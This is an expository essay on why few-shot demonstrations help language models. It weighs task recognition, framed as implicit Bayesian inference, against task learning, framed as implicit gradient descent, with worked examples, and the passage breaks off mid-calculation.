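# Task recognition and task learning: two explanations of why few-shot demonstrations work

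## What few-shot demonstrations contain, and two explanations of why they help

In-context learning is the improvement a language model shows on a task when its prompt includes worked examples of that task. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Researchers call each example a demonstration, and a prompt with a handful of them a few-shot prompt. Few-shot prompts often help a great deal, and researchers have disagreed about why since 2020. One explanation, task recognition, is that the demonstrations help the model identify a task it already learned in training. The other, task learning, is that the model learns a new rule from the demonstrations.

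Both explanations start from what a language model computes. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of each token given all the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights over millions of documents so that the token that actually came next gets a high probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. It only continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions.

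It is not obvious that such a model should be able to do tasks at all. Radford and colleagues guessed that the ability comes from web pages, which are full of accidental demonstrations. For example, someone quotes a French phrase and then gives its meaning in English, and a model that can translate will predict the English better than one that can't. A large enough model might therefore begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, because doing so improves its predictions.

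### A prompt with four labelled reviews

Take a base model and the following prompt, which has four labelled film reviews and a fifth without a label.

```
Review: A warm and funny film.              Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back.    Sentiment: negative
Review: The lead actor is superb.           Sentiment: positive
Review: The plot makes no sense.            Sentiment: negative
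Review: I would gladly watch it again.      Sentiment:
```

The model continues the text after the last "Sentiment:", and the token it gives the highest probability there is its answer. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) separate four things that demonstrations like these show. The first is the kind of input, here short opinions about films. The second is the label space, the set of answers the task allows, here "positive" and "negative". The third is the pairing of each review with its label, and the fourth is the layout, a review followed by its label, line after line. If an annotator had mixed up the labels, only the pairing would be wrong.

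Inside the model, every token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that each layer updates. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the current token's hidden state, so anything the four reviews contribute to the answer has to reach the final "Sentiment:" through these heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports separate heads for recognition and for learning. If so, the two terms would refer to different parts of the model as well as different behaviour.

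### Recognition and learning, defined

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, made the two explanations precise enough to test. Task recognition, in their sense, is identifying the task from the inputs and the labels and then answering from what pretraining taught. Film opinions next to the words "positive" and "negative" are a common sight on the web, and they are enough to identify sentiment classification. The model needs no help with the classifying itself. When only recognition is at work, the following equation holds:

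```
p(y | x_test, (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_K, y_K))  =  p(y | x_test, {x_1, ..., x_K}, {y_1, ..., y_K})
```

Here y is a possible answer, x_test is the unlabelled review, and K is the number of demonstrations, which is four in the film prompt. On the left side, the prediction depends on the pairs of reviews and labels. On the right side, it depends on the reviews and the labels separately, with no record of which label belonged to which review. If the two sides are equal, reassigning the labels among the reviews doesn't change the prediction. There are six ways to assign two "positive" and two "negative" labels to four reviews, including one that is entirely right and one that is entirely wrong. Pure recognition gives the same probability of "positive" after all six.

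The equation is an idealisation. A real model reads its demonstrations as a sequence, and reordering them can change its performance (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*).

Task learning is inferring a new input-to-answer mapping from the pairs in the prompt, so the pairing is essential. With correct labels, both mechanisms lead to "positive" for the fifth review, so good performance on a normal few-shot prompt is not evidence for one over the other. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to corrupt the prompt, and there are three standard ways to do that.

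| Labels on the four reviews | Answer under pure recognition | Answer under pure learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive |
| Shuffled, so that half are wrong | positive | a guess, since the pairs follow no rule |
| Reversed: praise is "negative", complaints are "positive" | positive | negative |
| Symbols: praise is "foo", complaints are "bar" | a guess between "foo" and "bar" | foo |

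Shuffling the labels removes the information in how they are paired with inputs and leaves nearly everything else in the prompt unchanged. A Stanford AI Lab post on in-context learning points out that ordinary supervised training fails completely when the labels are random, because it has to learn the link between input and label from them. A model that still classifies well after the shuffle must have learned that link in pretraining, the only other source.

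Reversing the labels in the demonstrations sets the two mechanisms against each other. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) do this for tasks with two labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, and score the model against the true answers. Accuracy above 50% means that the model is sticking to what it knew from pretraining, and accuracy below 50% means that it is following the demonstrations. A model that scores 80% with correct labels would score 20% if it followed the reversal perfectly.

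*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) instead counts the reversed answer as correct, so behaviour that scores 20% under Wei and colleagues' method would score 80% under this one. With three or more labels, no label has a single opposite, so the experimenter has to choose a fixed rearrangement. For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) replaces "entailment" with "neutral", "neutral" with "contradiction" and "contradiction" with "entailment".

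Using arbitrary symbols as labels tests for task learning without any such conflict. A model might still recognise from the reviews alone that the prompt is about sentiment, but nothing in pretraining ties "foo" to praise, so it can learn that link only from how the demonstrations pair reviews with symbols. The symbols must have no prior association with either label, which is hard to arrange. Pan and colleagues found that models tend to associate even "0" with "negative" before the demonstrations have had any effect, so they randomly reassigned symbols to labels for every prompt. With tests of this kind, they found that models use both mechanisms, in a balance that depends on model size.

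These definitions are strict, and some of the later disagreement comes from people using looser ones. In the Stanford AI Lab account, recognition is a form of Bayesian inference, and the pairing is further evidence about which known task the model should perform. Suppose a model knows two tasks that use the labels "positive" and "negative", judging a reviewer's opinion of a film and judging the mood of the film's story. A review that calls a film a bleak masterpiece would be positive in the first task and negative in the second. Correct pairs would help the model choose between the two tasks without learning either. So a violation of the equation shows that the pairing matters, but not that the model has learned a new mapping.

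The evidence for learning is also ambiguous. A model that answers "foo" may be recognising something more general, such as a familiar task under a simple code, since the web has plenty of texts that set up a code and then use it. Pan and colleagues concede that what they measure as learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Sewon Min, of Min and colleagues, goes further in an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*. Min argues that if learning means gaining a new ability, it requires changes to the weights, and whatever happens in the prompt is a consequence of pretraining. This position is coherent, but it settles the dispute by definition, so no result with reversed labels or symbols could count against it.

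Mao and colleagues prefer the broader terms skill recognition and skill learning, which they distinguish by whether the model acquired, in pretraining, the process that generated the demonstrations. This distinction covers much more than classification, but it is hard to apply to a large base model because one would have to know what the model had acquired from a large part of the web. The narrower definitions are easier to test, since one can shuffle the demonstrations' labels and look at the result.

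### Where the dispute began

Few-shot prompting became popular with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (weights). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it in three conditions: zero-shot, with only an instruction; one-shot, with an instruction and one demonstration; and few-shot, with as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On many tasks, the gap between the conditions was wider for larger models.

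Brown and colleagues described this as meta-learning, or learning to learn. Pretraining is a slow outer loop in which the model develops a range of skills, and reading the prompt is a fast inner loop in which it uses those skills to adapt to or recognise the task. They called the inner loop in-context learning. They noted in a footnote that these terms are neutral on whether the model learns new tasks or recognises patterns from training, though the name and the paper's title can suggest that GPT-3 learns tasks from its prompt. In the section on limitations, they treated the question as open and expected tasks to fall at different points on a spectrum between the two. Unscrambling words, or using a made-up word after seeing its definition, seemed to them like skills the model learns from the prompt, while translation clearly had to come from pretraining.

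Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, disagreed with the common reading. They argued that GPT-3 often learns nothing from the examples, and that the main function of a few-shot prompt is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks". A few sentence pairs cannot teach French vocabulary or grammar, so in translation, at least, the examples must help in some other way. If they only indicate the task, a prompt with no examples should be able to do the same.

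To check this, they tested French-to-English translation on Babbage and Curie, two smaller GPT-3 models. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the GPT-3 paper | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Format of the GPT-3 paper | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Names of the two languages, each with a colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
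| Names of the two languages, each with a colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Names of the two languages, each with a colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Sentence introducing a "masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples scores more than five points higher than ten examples in the old format, and adding ten examples to the colon prompt gains only a tenth of a point. A single example lowers the score. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and concluded that the model was treating the example as an earlier part of the same story, so its meaning carried over into the translation. On Babbage, the colon prompt scores lower than the ten examples in the old format, and only the "masterful translator" sentence scores higher.

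This is fairly good evidence about translation but thin evidence about few-shot prompting in general, because Reynolds and McDonell give scores for only one task, and Brown and colleagues had already attributed that task to pretraining. The comparison also makes the zero-shot prompts look better than they should. Reynolds and McDonell had limited access to the models and could not rerun the 64-example test in the GPT-3 paper, which reported scores of 36.4 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 38.3 for one with 13 billion. No zero-shot prompt reached either score. Reynolds and McDonell took those two models to be Babbage and Curie, but Babbage and Curie were probably each one size smaller than they assumed. Both Pan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues put Babbage at 1.3 billion parameters and Curie at 6.7 billion. If that is right, Curie scored 33.3 with no examples, compared with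 the published 36.4 with 64 examples. Prompts without examples can provide most of the benefit of the examples, but perhaps not all of it.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest. They agree about translation but differ over what to assume about other tasks. Textbooks don't share a default assumption either. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning both as learning to solve new problems from demonstrations and as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives only the second description.

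The two explanations lead to different advice for prompt writers. If one of the four film reviews has the wrong label, then under task learning a quarter of the training data is wrong, and the remedy is to check every answer and add more examples. Under task recognition the mistake does little harm, and it is more useful to make the task unmistakable, with reviews that resemble the one to classify, plain words for the labels and a consistent layout. It may even be better to drop the examples. Reynolds and McDonell recommend looking for a "signifier", their term for any pattern that brings out the intended behaviour, such as the name of the task or a familiar situation. For instance, they suggest staging a dialogue between a teacher and a student to get patient and thorough explanations. The choice of explanation also matters when demonstrations are meant to make a base model behave as an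 assistant, because their answers might need to be right or might only need to sound like an assistant's.

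## The case for recognition: demonstrations as evidence about a known task

Reynolds and McDonell argued that demonstrations help GPT-3 find a task it already knows, but they didn't explain why training on web text would produce this ability. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed an explanation and proved that it holds under certain assumptions. Ordinary documents keep to a subject and a style, so a model that predicts text well has to work out what kind of document it is reading. A few-shot prompt also looks like part of a document, and each demonstration gives the model more evidence about what kind.

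In one example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Wikipedia biographies typically go from name to nationality to occupation, so the model already learned in pretraining to follow a name with a nationality, and the demonstrations only have to indicate that it should do so here.

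After "German", a normal biography would continue with "physicist", but the prompt jumps to another person. Such jumps are rare in pretraining data, so the prompt as a whole is very improbable. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the model can infer the right task anyway.

### From documents to a posterior

Xie and colleagues assume that every document has a latent concept θ, an unobserved variable that governs how the text unfolds. Each concept has a prior probability p(θ), which is how often it occurs among the documents. They model each concept as a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unobserved states generates the text. Each state depends only on the one before it and emits one token, and the concept sets the probabilities of moving between states.

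Suppose that a language model has learned this distribution exactly. By the rules of probability, its prediction is then an average over concepts:

```
p(output | prompt)  =  Σ_θ  p(output | prompt, θ) · p(θ | prompt)
```

The first factor is the prediction given the concept θ, and the second is the posterior, the probability of θ given the prompt. (Xie and colleagues write an integral because they allow a continuous range of concepts.) If the model predicts the documents perfectly, its probabilities match the formula whether or not it carries out this calculation explicitly.

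By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(prompt | θ) · p(θ), so a concept gains weight by making the prompt probable. Let θ* be the concept behind the demonstrations. Dividing every term by the same number, p(prompt | θ*), leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged and gives

```
p(output | prompt)  ∝  Σ_θ  p(output | prompt, θ) · exp(n · r_n(θ)) · p(θ)

where  r_n(θ)  =  (1/n) · log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]
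```

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and r_n(θ) compares how well θ and θ* account for the prompt, per demonstration. For θ* itself, r_n is 0, so the factor exp(n · r_n) is always 1. For a wrong concept with r_n = −0.5, the factor is about 0.14 after four demonstrations and 0.00005 after twenty. If r_n settles at a negative value for every wrong concept, their terms shrink toward zero as n grows, and θ* alone determines the answer in the limit.

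Whether r_n becomes negative depends on the unnatural joins between demonstrations. Xie and colleagues call θ* distinguishable if, for every other concept θ,

```
Σ_{j=1..k}  KL_j(θ* ‖ θ)  >  ε_start + ε_delim
```

The left side is the signal within one demonstration of k tokens. KL_j is the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at the j-th token, which measures how far θ's prediction is from the prompt's own distribution and is zero if the two match. The right side is the error from joining demonstrations together. The term ε_start allows for demonstrations that begin where the concept would rarely begin. The term ε_delim comes from the delimiter, the token that separates demonstrations, and is small if the delimiter is about equally likely under all concepts, which is why a line break is a good choice.

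So each demonstration has to provide more evidence for the right concept than its join adds in error. Longer demonstrations help meet this condition, but more demonstrations don't, because each adds another join. If the condition holds, the model's error rate approaches the lowest possible as demonstrations accumulate. If some concept is too similar to θ* for the condition to hold, confusing the two does limited harm, since they predict similar answers. Xie and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the excess error in this case falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

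The condition also explains why the inputs count as evidence. If a demonstration has nine input tokens and one answer token, all ten contribute to the left side. The layout words "Review:" and "Sentiment:" in the film prompt are also tokens inside each demonstration, so they help to identify the task just as the opinions do. Only the line break between demonstrations belongs on the right side.

Xie and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, a passage-completion task. Although the test passages were all short, accuracy was higher with five demonstrations of 500–600 characters (70.7%) than with five of 200–300 characters (69.8%). Repeating the five short demonstrations to lengthen the prompt gave 69.6%, so the gain didn't come from prompt length alone. Ten different short demonstrations gave 71.4%. The results go in the predicted direction, but the 0.9-point gain from longer demonstrations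 is small.

### Three tasks and four film reviews

The prompt with four film reviews can serve as a worked example, with invented numbers. Suppose the model knows only three tasks: sentiment, with a prior of 0.0099; reversed sentiment, in which praise is "negative", with a prior of 0.0001; and "other", which covers everything else, with a prior of 0.99. The words in each demonstration are ten times as probable under either sentiment task as under "other". A label is correct with probability 0.9 under sentiment, 0.1 under reversed sentiment and 0.5 under "other". If two of the four labels are wrong, the weights are

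```
sentiment   0.0099 × 10^4 × 0.9² × 0.1²  =  0.802
reversed    0.0001 × 10^4 × 0.1² × 0.9²  =  0.008
other       0.99   × 1    × 0.5^4        =  0.062
```

and dividing each by their sum, 0.872, gives the posterior. The table does the same for other labels. Its last column averages the three tasks' predictions for the fifth review, "I would gladly watch it again", ignoring for simplicity what that review itself reveals about the task.

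| Labels on the four reviews | Sentiment | Reversed | Other | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.99% | 0.01% | 99% | 50% |
| All correct | 99.9% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Two wrong | 92% | 0.9% | 7% | 86% |
| All reversed | 1.4% | 90% | 8.5% | 14% |

Most of the evidence that the task is sentiment classification comes from the words in the reviews. The four reviews without labels would raise the probability of that task from about 1% to 98%, while four correct labels on uninformative text would raise it only to 9.5%. Mislabeling half of the reviews therefore has little effect, which fits the later finding by Min and colleagues that random labels often reduce accuracy only slightly.

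Pan and colleagues' equation for pure recognition holds approximately here when the labels are correct or mixed, because the probability of "positive" stays between 86% and 90%. It fails badly when all four labels are reversed. The model then answers "negative" without learning anything new, because it could already do the reversed-sentiment task and four labels were enough to outweigh that task's low prior probability.

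### Tests on artificial documents

Nobody knows which concepts are in a web-scale corpus, so Xie and colleagues built a small artificial corpus with five concepts, called GINC (the Generative IN-Context learning dataset). Its words are meaningless strings of letters, arranged in a table of ten entities and ten properties. Each document is a walk through this table that usually stays with the same entity while the property changes, much as a biography stays with one person and moves from name to nationality to occupation. The concept sets the probabilities of moving from one property to another.

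They trained Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, and LSTMs, an older type, on 1,000 of these documents, about 10 million tokens in total. They then gave the networks prompts with 0 to 64 demonstrations, each 3 to 10 tokens long, and measured how accurately the networks predicted the last token of one further example. For both types, accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts.

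Three changes to the set-up removed the effect. When all the pretraining documents came from a single concept, demonstrations didn't help, since there was nothing to infer. When the documents contained every possible token transition but at random, in-context learning also failed, so variety alone isn't enough. When Xie and colleagues kept the normal pretraining but drew the prompts from five new concepts, the model could not do the new tasks.

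A Transformer with four layers was tested on ten sets of four demonstrations, each in all 24 orders, and its accuracy on the same set varied by 10 to 40 points depending on the order. Order can affect even the ideal predictor here, because the joins between demonstrations have different probabilities in different orders. But the theory treats the joins as a limited source of error and gives no reason to expect swings this large.

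In a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable text, the first few demonstrations lowered accuracy below its level with no demonstrations, and further ones recovered the loss. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's odd structure interferes with the model's predictions until there is enough evidence to outweigh it. Reynolds and McDonell's translation scores also dropped at first, but they attributed the drop to the meaning of the example.

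Larger Transformers also did better. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50, accuracy was 60% with four layers, 81% with twelve and 85% with sixteen. The twelve- and sixteen-layer models had the same loss on held-out documents, so Xie and colleagues conclude that size may help in ways beyond a better fit. This is weak evidence, because the two models' error ranges overlap and the twelve-layer model does slightly better with a vocabulary of 150. An LSTM with fewer parameters than any of these Transformers scored 96%.

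The GINC experiments show that a network can acquire in-context learning just by predicting documents with latent concepts, without any training on prompts. Because Xie and colleagues designed the corpus to fit the theory, the results can't establish that GPT-3 acquired it this way. The ablations show that the concepts are necessary in GINC, but models trained on web text may acquire in-context learning in other ways.

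### How closely trained models match the ideal

The derivation applies only to a model that has learned its training distribution exactly, which no real model has done. The Gradient reports a related objection from Gabriel Poesia. Xie and colleagues prove that a Bayesian predictor would reach the lowest possible error rate, but that doesn't mean every model with that error rate behaves like a Bayesian predictor, because two models can agree on the most probable answer every time and still assign it different probabilities.

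A partial answer is that pretraining scores the probability a model gives to the next token, which is a stricter test than whether its top answer is right. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, point out that only the Bayesian predictor that knows the family of sources and the prior minimises this training loss on average. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences whose parameters change every time, and measured how close the models get to this predictor.

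The simplest sources were biased coins. One model trained on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. On new 20% or 80% coins, the first model's total loss over 256 flips was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between two exact Bayesian predictors with the corresponding priors was 2.290 bits. Matching the Bayesian predictor took more layers and training when the structure was harder to detect. In one set of sequences, each symbol stood for a pair of independent variables under a code that changed from sequence to sequence. Two-layer models did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training had an excess loss of 0.040 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, close to the 0.038 of a Bayesian predictor that accounts for the pairs.

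Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, studied the same question mathematically for a simplified transformer that predicts numbers from examples. They split its error into the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the ideal predictor, and it shrinks with more pretraining. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has about the task. If pretraining mixed several types of task, such as linear and curved functions, the uncertainty about the type falls exponentially with the number of examples, much as exp(n · r_n) does in Xie and colleagues' proof. The remaining uncertainty is about the particular function, for example the slope of a line. So a model can recognise the type of task quickly and still have much to infer about the function. Both are Bayesian inference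 in this theory.

Both results concern prompts that resemble the training data. Wakayama and Suzuki find that if the inputs in the prompt come from a different distribution than the training inputs, the bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the distance between the two distributions. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, found a similar weakness by experiment. They had a small transformer continue a prompt many times and estimated the latent task from each completed sequence. The spread of these estimates approximates the model's posterior. In a coin-flipping model, it closely matched the exact posterior. In a model trained on eight linear regression tasks, it matched on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it matched neither of the two posteriors computed for comparison.

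Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the model or their method failed in that case. They also don't know whether the method works on large language models, and they suggest trying it first on small models of personas. The mismatch is still a concern for Xie and colleagues' argument, because few-shot prompts are improbable text, and pretraining pushes a model towards the Bayesian answer least strongly on text it rarely sees.

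### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested full-sized language models directly. They used data for which order is irrelevant, such as coin flips, which statisticians call exchangeable. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that, under mild conditions, a predictor treats data as exchangeable exactly when it behaves like a Bayesian averaging over some hidden parameter. Such a predictor must have the martingale property:

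```
p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z_1, ..., Z_n)  =  p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z_1, ..., Z_n)     for every k ≥ 1
```

A Bayesian who initially considers every bias of a coin equally likely, and then sees 30 heads in 50 flips, gives heads a probability of 31/52, or about 60%, on both the next flip and flip 100. A language model can generate flips 51 to 99 itself before predicting flip 100. These flips will shift its prediction in any single run, but the shifts should cancel out over many runs, because flips that the model made up contain no information about the coin. If the average prediction changes, the model has in effect learned from its own output, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

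They derived three checks from this. The average of the generated data should stay constant along the sequence. Later changes should be uncorrelated with earlier values. The model's uncertainty about the hidden parameter should shrink with more data as fast as a Bayesian model's would. They compared a Bayesian reference model with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

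After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed the first two checks when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on the shorter continuations. GPT-3.5 failed in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a text version with patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral were closer to the reference. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

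I think the bell-curve failures rule out exact Bayesian inference for the models tested. Long continuations could be an unfair test, because a model that makes an error once in a hundred steps will make at least one in 63% of 100-step runs. To guard against this, Falck and colleagues kept the runs short and removed outliers, and the failures are still clear.

These results are weaker evidence against task recognition. A model can identify sentiment classification from four reviews even if its probabilities drift over 50 data points that it generates itself. The test also can't separate recognition from learning, because a Bayesian learner that starts with a very broad prior and works out a new rule from the data would pass it too.

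Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the negative result and ask how much the violations cost. Their measure is the extra loss on the next observation compared with an exact Bayesian predictor. For demonstrations in an arbitrary order, this cost has two components:

```
average cost of a single order  =  cost of the prediction averaged over orders
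                                   +  cost of relying on one order
```

The second component is zero for an exact Bayesian and positive for a model whose predictions depend on order. Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions before computing the total. After 256 binary observations, it was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

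With that much data, counting frequencies works almost as well as Bayesian inference, so small samples distinguish the two better. After one observation of a four-symbol source, the 7B model was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies. But raw frequencies are a weak baseline because they give unseen symbols a probability of zero. Adding one to each count fixes this, and the models were about as close to that rule as to the Bayesian reference. The rule is itself Bayesian with a slightly different prior, so this similarity isn't evidence against the Bayesian reading.

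Chlon and colleagues traced the effect of order to positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer each token's position. When they restarted the position numbers at each demonstration, the variance due to order fell about 21-fold and loss rose slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaging Qwen2.5 7B's predictions over 16 orders of eight demonstrations changed accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference within the noise and much smaller than the swings in GINC.

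The two papers are largely compatible, because Chlon and colleagues score single predictions, while Falck and colleagues have the models generate repeatedly from their own output. A small error per step can have little effect in the first test and still add up in the second. *Position* (2025) reports an intermediate case in prior-fitted networks, which are transformers trained on data sampled from a prior chosen by the designer. In a very small experiment, their predictions became slightly too narrow over the first few self-generated samples, violating the martingale property, and then stabilised. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a language model's successive answers to a question. If the property holds, the predictions settle on a limit, and the spread of possible limits can measure the model's uncertainty.

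Other recent evidence is less favourable. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares the beliefs that language models express after a series of experiments with those of an exact Bayesian given the same results. When models from several families and years answered without reasoning first, their beliefs diverged substantially from the Bayesian's after only a few experiments and broke basic rules of probability more than half the time. A model may be good at expressing beliefs and bad at assigning next-token probabilities, or the reverse. But these results suggest that "implicit Bayesian inference" should not be taken to mean that a language model can report sensible posteriors.

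It is also unclear whether models average over concepts, as the formula requires, or settle on a single one. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 coin flips that repeat a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. With few flips, the model continued with random-looking output, but as the number of flips grew, it switched sharply to repeating the pattern. They take this sharpness as a sign that the model selects the most probable concept and ignores the rest. I find this only suggestive, because an average can change quickly too. In the film example, averaging alone raises the probability of reversed sentiment from 35% after three reversed labels to 90% after four.

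### Tasks outside the prior

Xie and colleagues' proof also assumes that the concept behind the prompt is one of the pretraining concepts. This assumption matters more for the dispute between recognition and learning than exactness does, because a concept with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero after any number of demonstrations.

Suppose the film example no longer includes reversed sentiment as a candidate task, and all the labels are reversed again. After four demonstrations, "other" has a probability of 86%, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 55%, close to a guess. After ten, sentiment is back at 91%, even though every demonstration contradicts it, and the probability of "positive" is 86%. Sentiment recovers because the words keep adding evidence for it and no task that the model knows fits the labels better.

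Real transformers can fail in this way. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, the models had learned a fixed code in which each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of variables, and the test sequences used a scrambled version of that code. A Bayesian predictor that knows only the original code can never fully adapt. For one setting, Feder and Urbanke calculated that this predictor's excess loss would approach 2.237 bits per token as the sequence grew. The transformer's excess loss was 2.309 bits after 1,024 tokens. The failure on new concepts in GINC is of the same kind, although Xie and colleagues didn't compare it with a predicted value.

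How restrictive the assumption is depends on what counts as a known task. The Gradient reports Ferenc Huszár's criticism that Xie and colleagues assume the task in the prompt is very closely related to the pretraining documents, which makes it more like completing a sequence than classifying something. The nationality task fits this assumption well because biographies contain the same step that the demonstrations show, but it is harder to think of documents that label film reviews "foo" and "bar".

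Xie and colleagues suggest one way to loosen the assumption. A concept might have separate parts for content and for operations such as copying or reordering, and a model could then put familiar parts together in combinations that did not appear in pretraining. It is partly an empirical question whether pretraining can produce a prior broad enough to cover unseen tasks. But the more combinations count as known, the less the recognition account rules out, and a broad enough prior would cover even labels like "foo" and "bar".

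## The case for learning: demonstrations as training data inside the prompt

The recognition account applies only if the model already learned the task in pretraining. On the learning account, pretraining can also give a model a general method for working out new tasks, which uses the demonstrations as training data. The clearest evidence comes from small transformers trained without any text.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions. For each prompt, they drew 20 new random weights, w, and a series of random inputs, each a list of 20 numbers. The answer to an input x was w·x, the sum of each number times its weight. The network read inputs and answers in turn and had to predict each answer from the pairs before it. It saw 32 million prompts in training.

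Least squares, the standard method for this problem, finds the weights that fit the examples with the smallest squared error. Because there are 20 unknown weights, 20 examples determine them exactly, and least squares then makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1.

Garg and colleagues checked whether the network could have done this by retrieving a similar function from training. Even the best match among all 32 million training functions would leave an error of about 0.2. A version trained on only 10,000 distinct functions did about as well as the original, although the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.5. So the network must have been computing weights that were not in its training data.

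The method also worked on some prompts unlike those in training. In one test, every example input had the same pattern of plus and minus signs, while the new input usually had a different one. The error after 40 examples was only 0.004, which rules out copying the answers of nearby examples. The error was much higher, at 0.58, for inputs three times the normal size.

Transformers also learned classes of functions harder than linear ones. Given 100 examples of a random decision tree, a transformer had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when Garg and colleagues gave it only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees depend on. Another transformer, trained on functions computed by small neural networks, could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples.

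### How an attention layer can do a step of gradient descent

These results don't explain how a network with fixed weights can fit a function to data. One possible explanation is gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. It measures the error on some examples, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Two concurrent papers, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) and *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022), showed that a transformer can do this while reading its prompt. The transformer's own weights stay fixed while it updates the weights of a small model implicit in its activations.

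Suppose that the small model predicts w·x, and that its loss is half the sum of its squared errors. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

```
w_new  =  w + η · Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i) · x_i
```

Each example pulls the weights towards its own input x_i, in proportion to the error on that example. If w starts at zero, the error is just y_i, and the prediction for a new input becomes

```
w_new · x_test  =  η · Σ_i y_i · (x_i · x_test)
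```

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) uses this form, which compares the new input with each example input, multiplies each result by that example's answer, and adds up the products.

An attention head does almost the same thing. Each token has three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The head scores an earlier token by multiplying its key with the current token's query, and then adds up the values in proportion to the scores. Standard attention first puts the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues leave out this step, which gives linear attention. They also assume that each token holds both an input and its answer, with a zero in place of the missing answer. The following choices then reproduce the formula:

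1. The key of each example is its input, x_i.
2. The query of the last token is the new input, x_test.
3. The value of each example is its answer, y_i.
4. The layer multiplies the sum by η.

(Their own version gives the values a minus sign and reverses it when reading out the prediction.)

Two examples follow the rule y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are the two numbers in the input. The right answer for the new input is 7.

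```
Examples:  (1, 0) → 2     (1, 1) → 5
New input: (2, 1)         Learning rate: 0.4

Gradient descent:  w = 0.4 × [2·(1, 0) + 5·(1, 1)] = (2.8, 2.0)
                   prediction = 2.8 × 2 + 2.0 × 1 = 7.6

Attention:         scores = (1, 0)·(2, 1) = 2  and  (1, 1)·(2, 1) = 3
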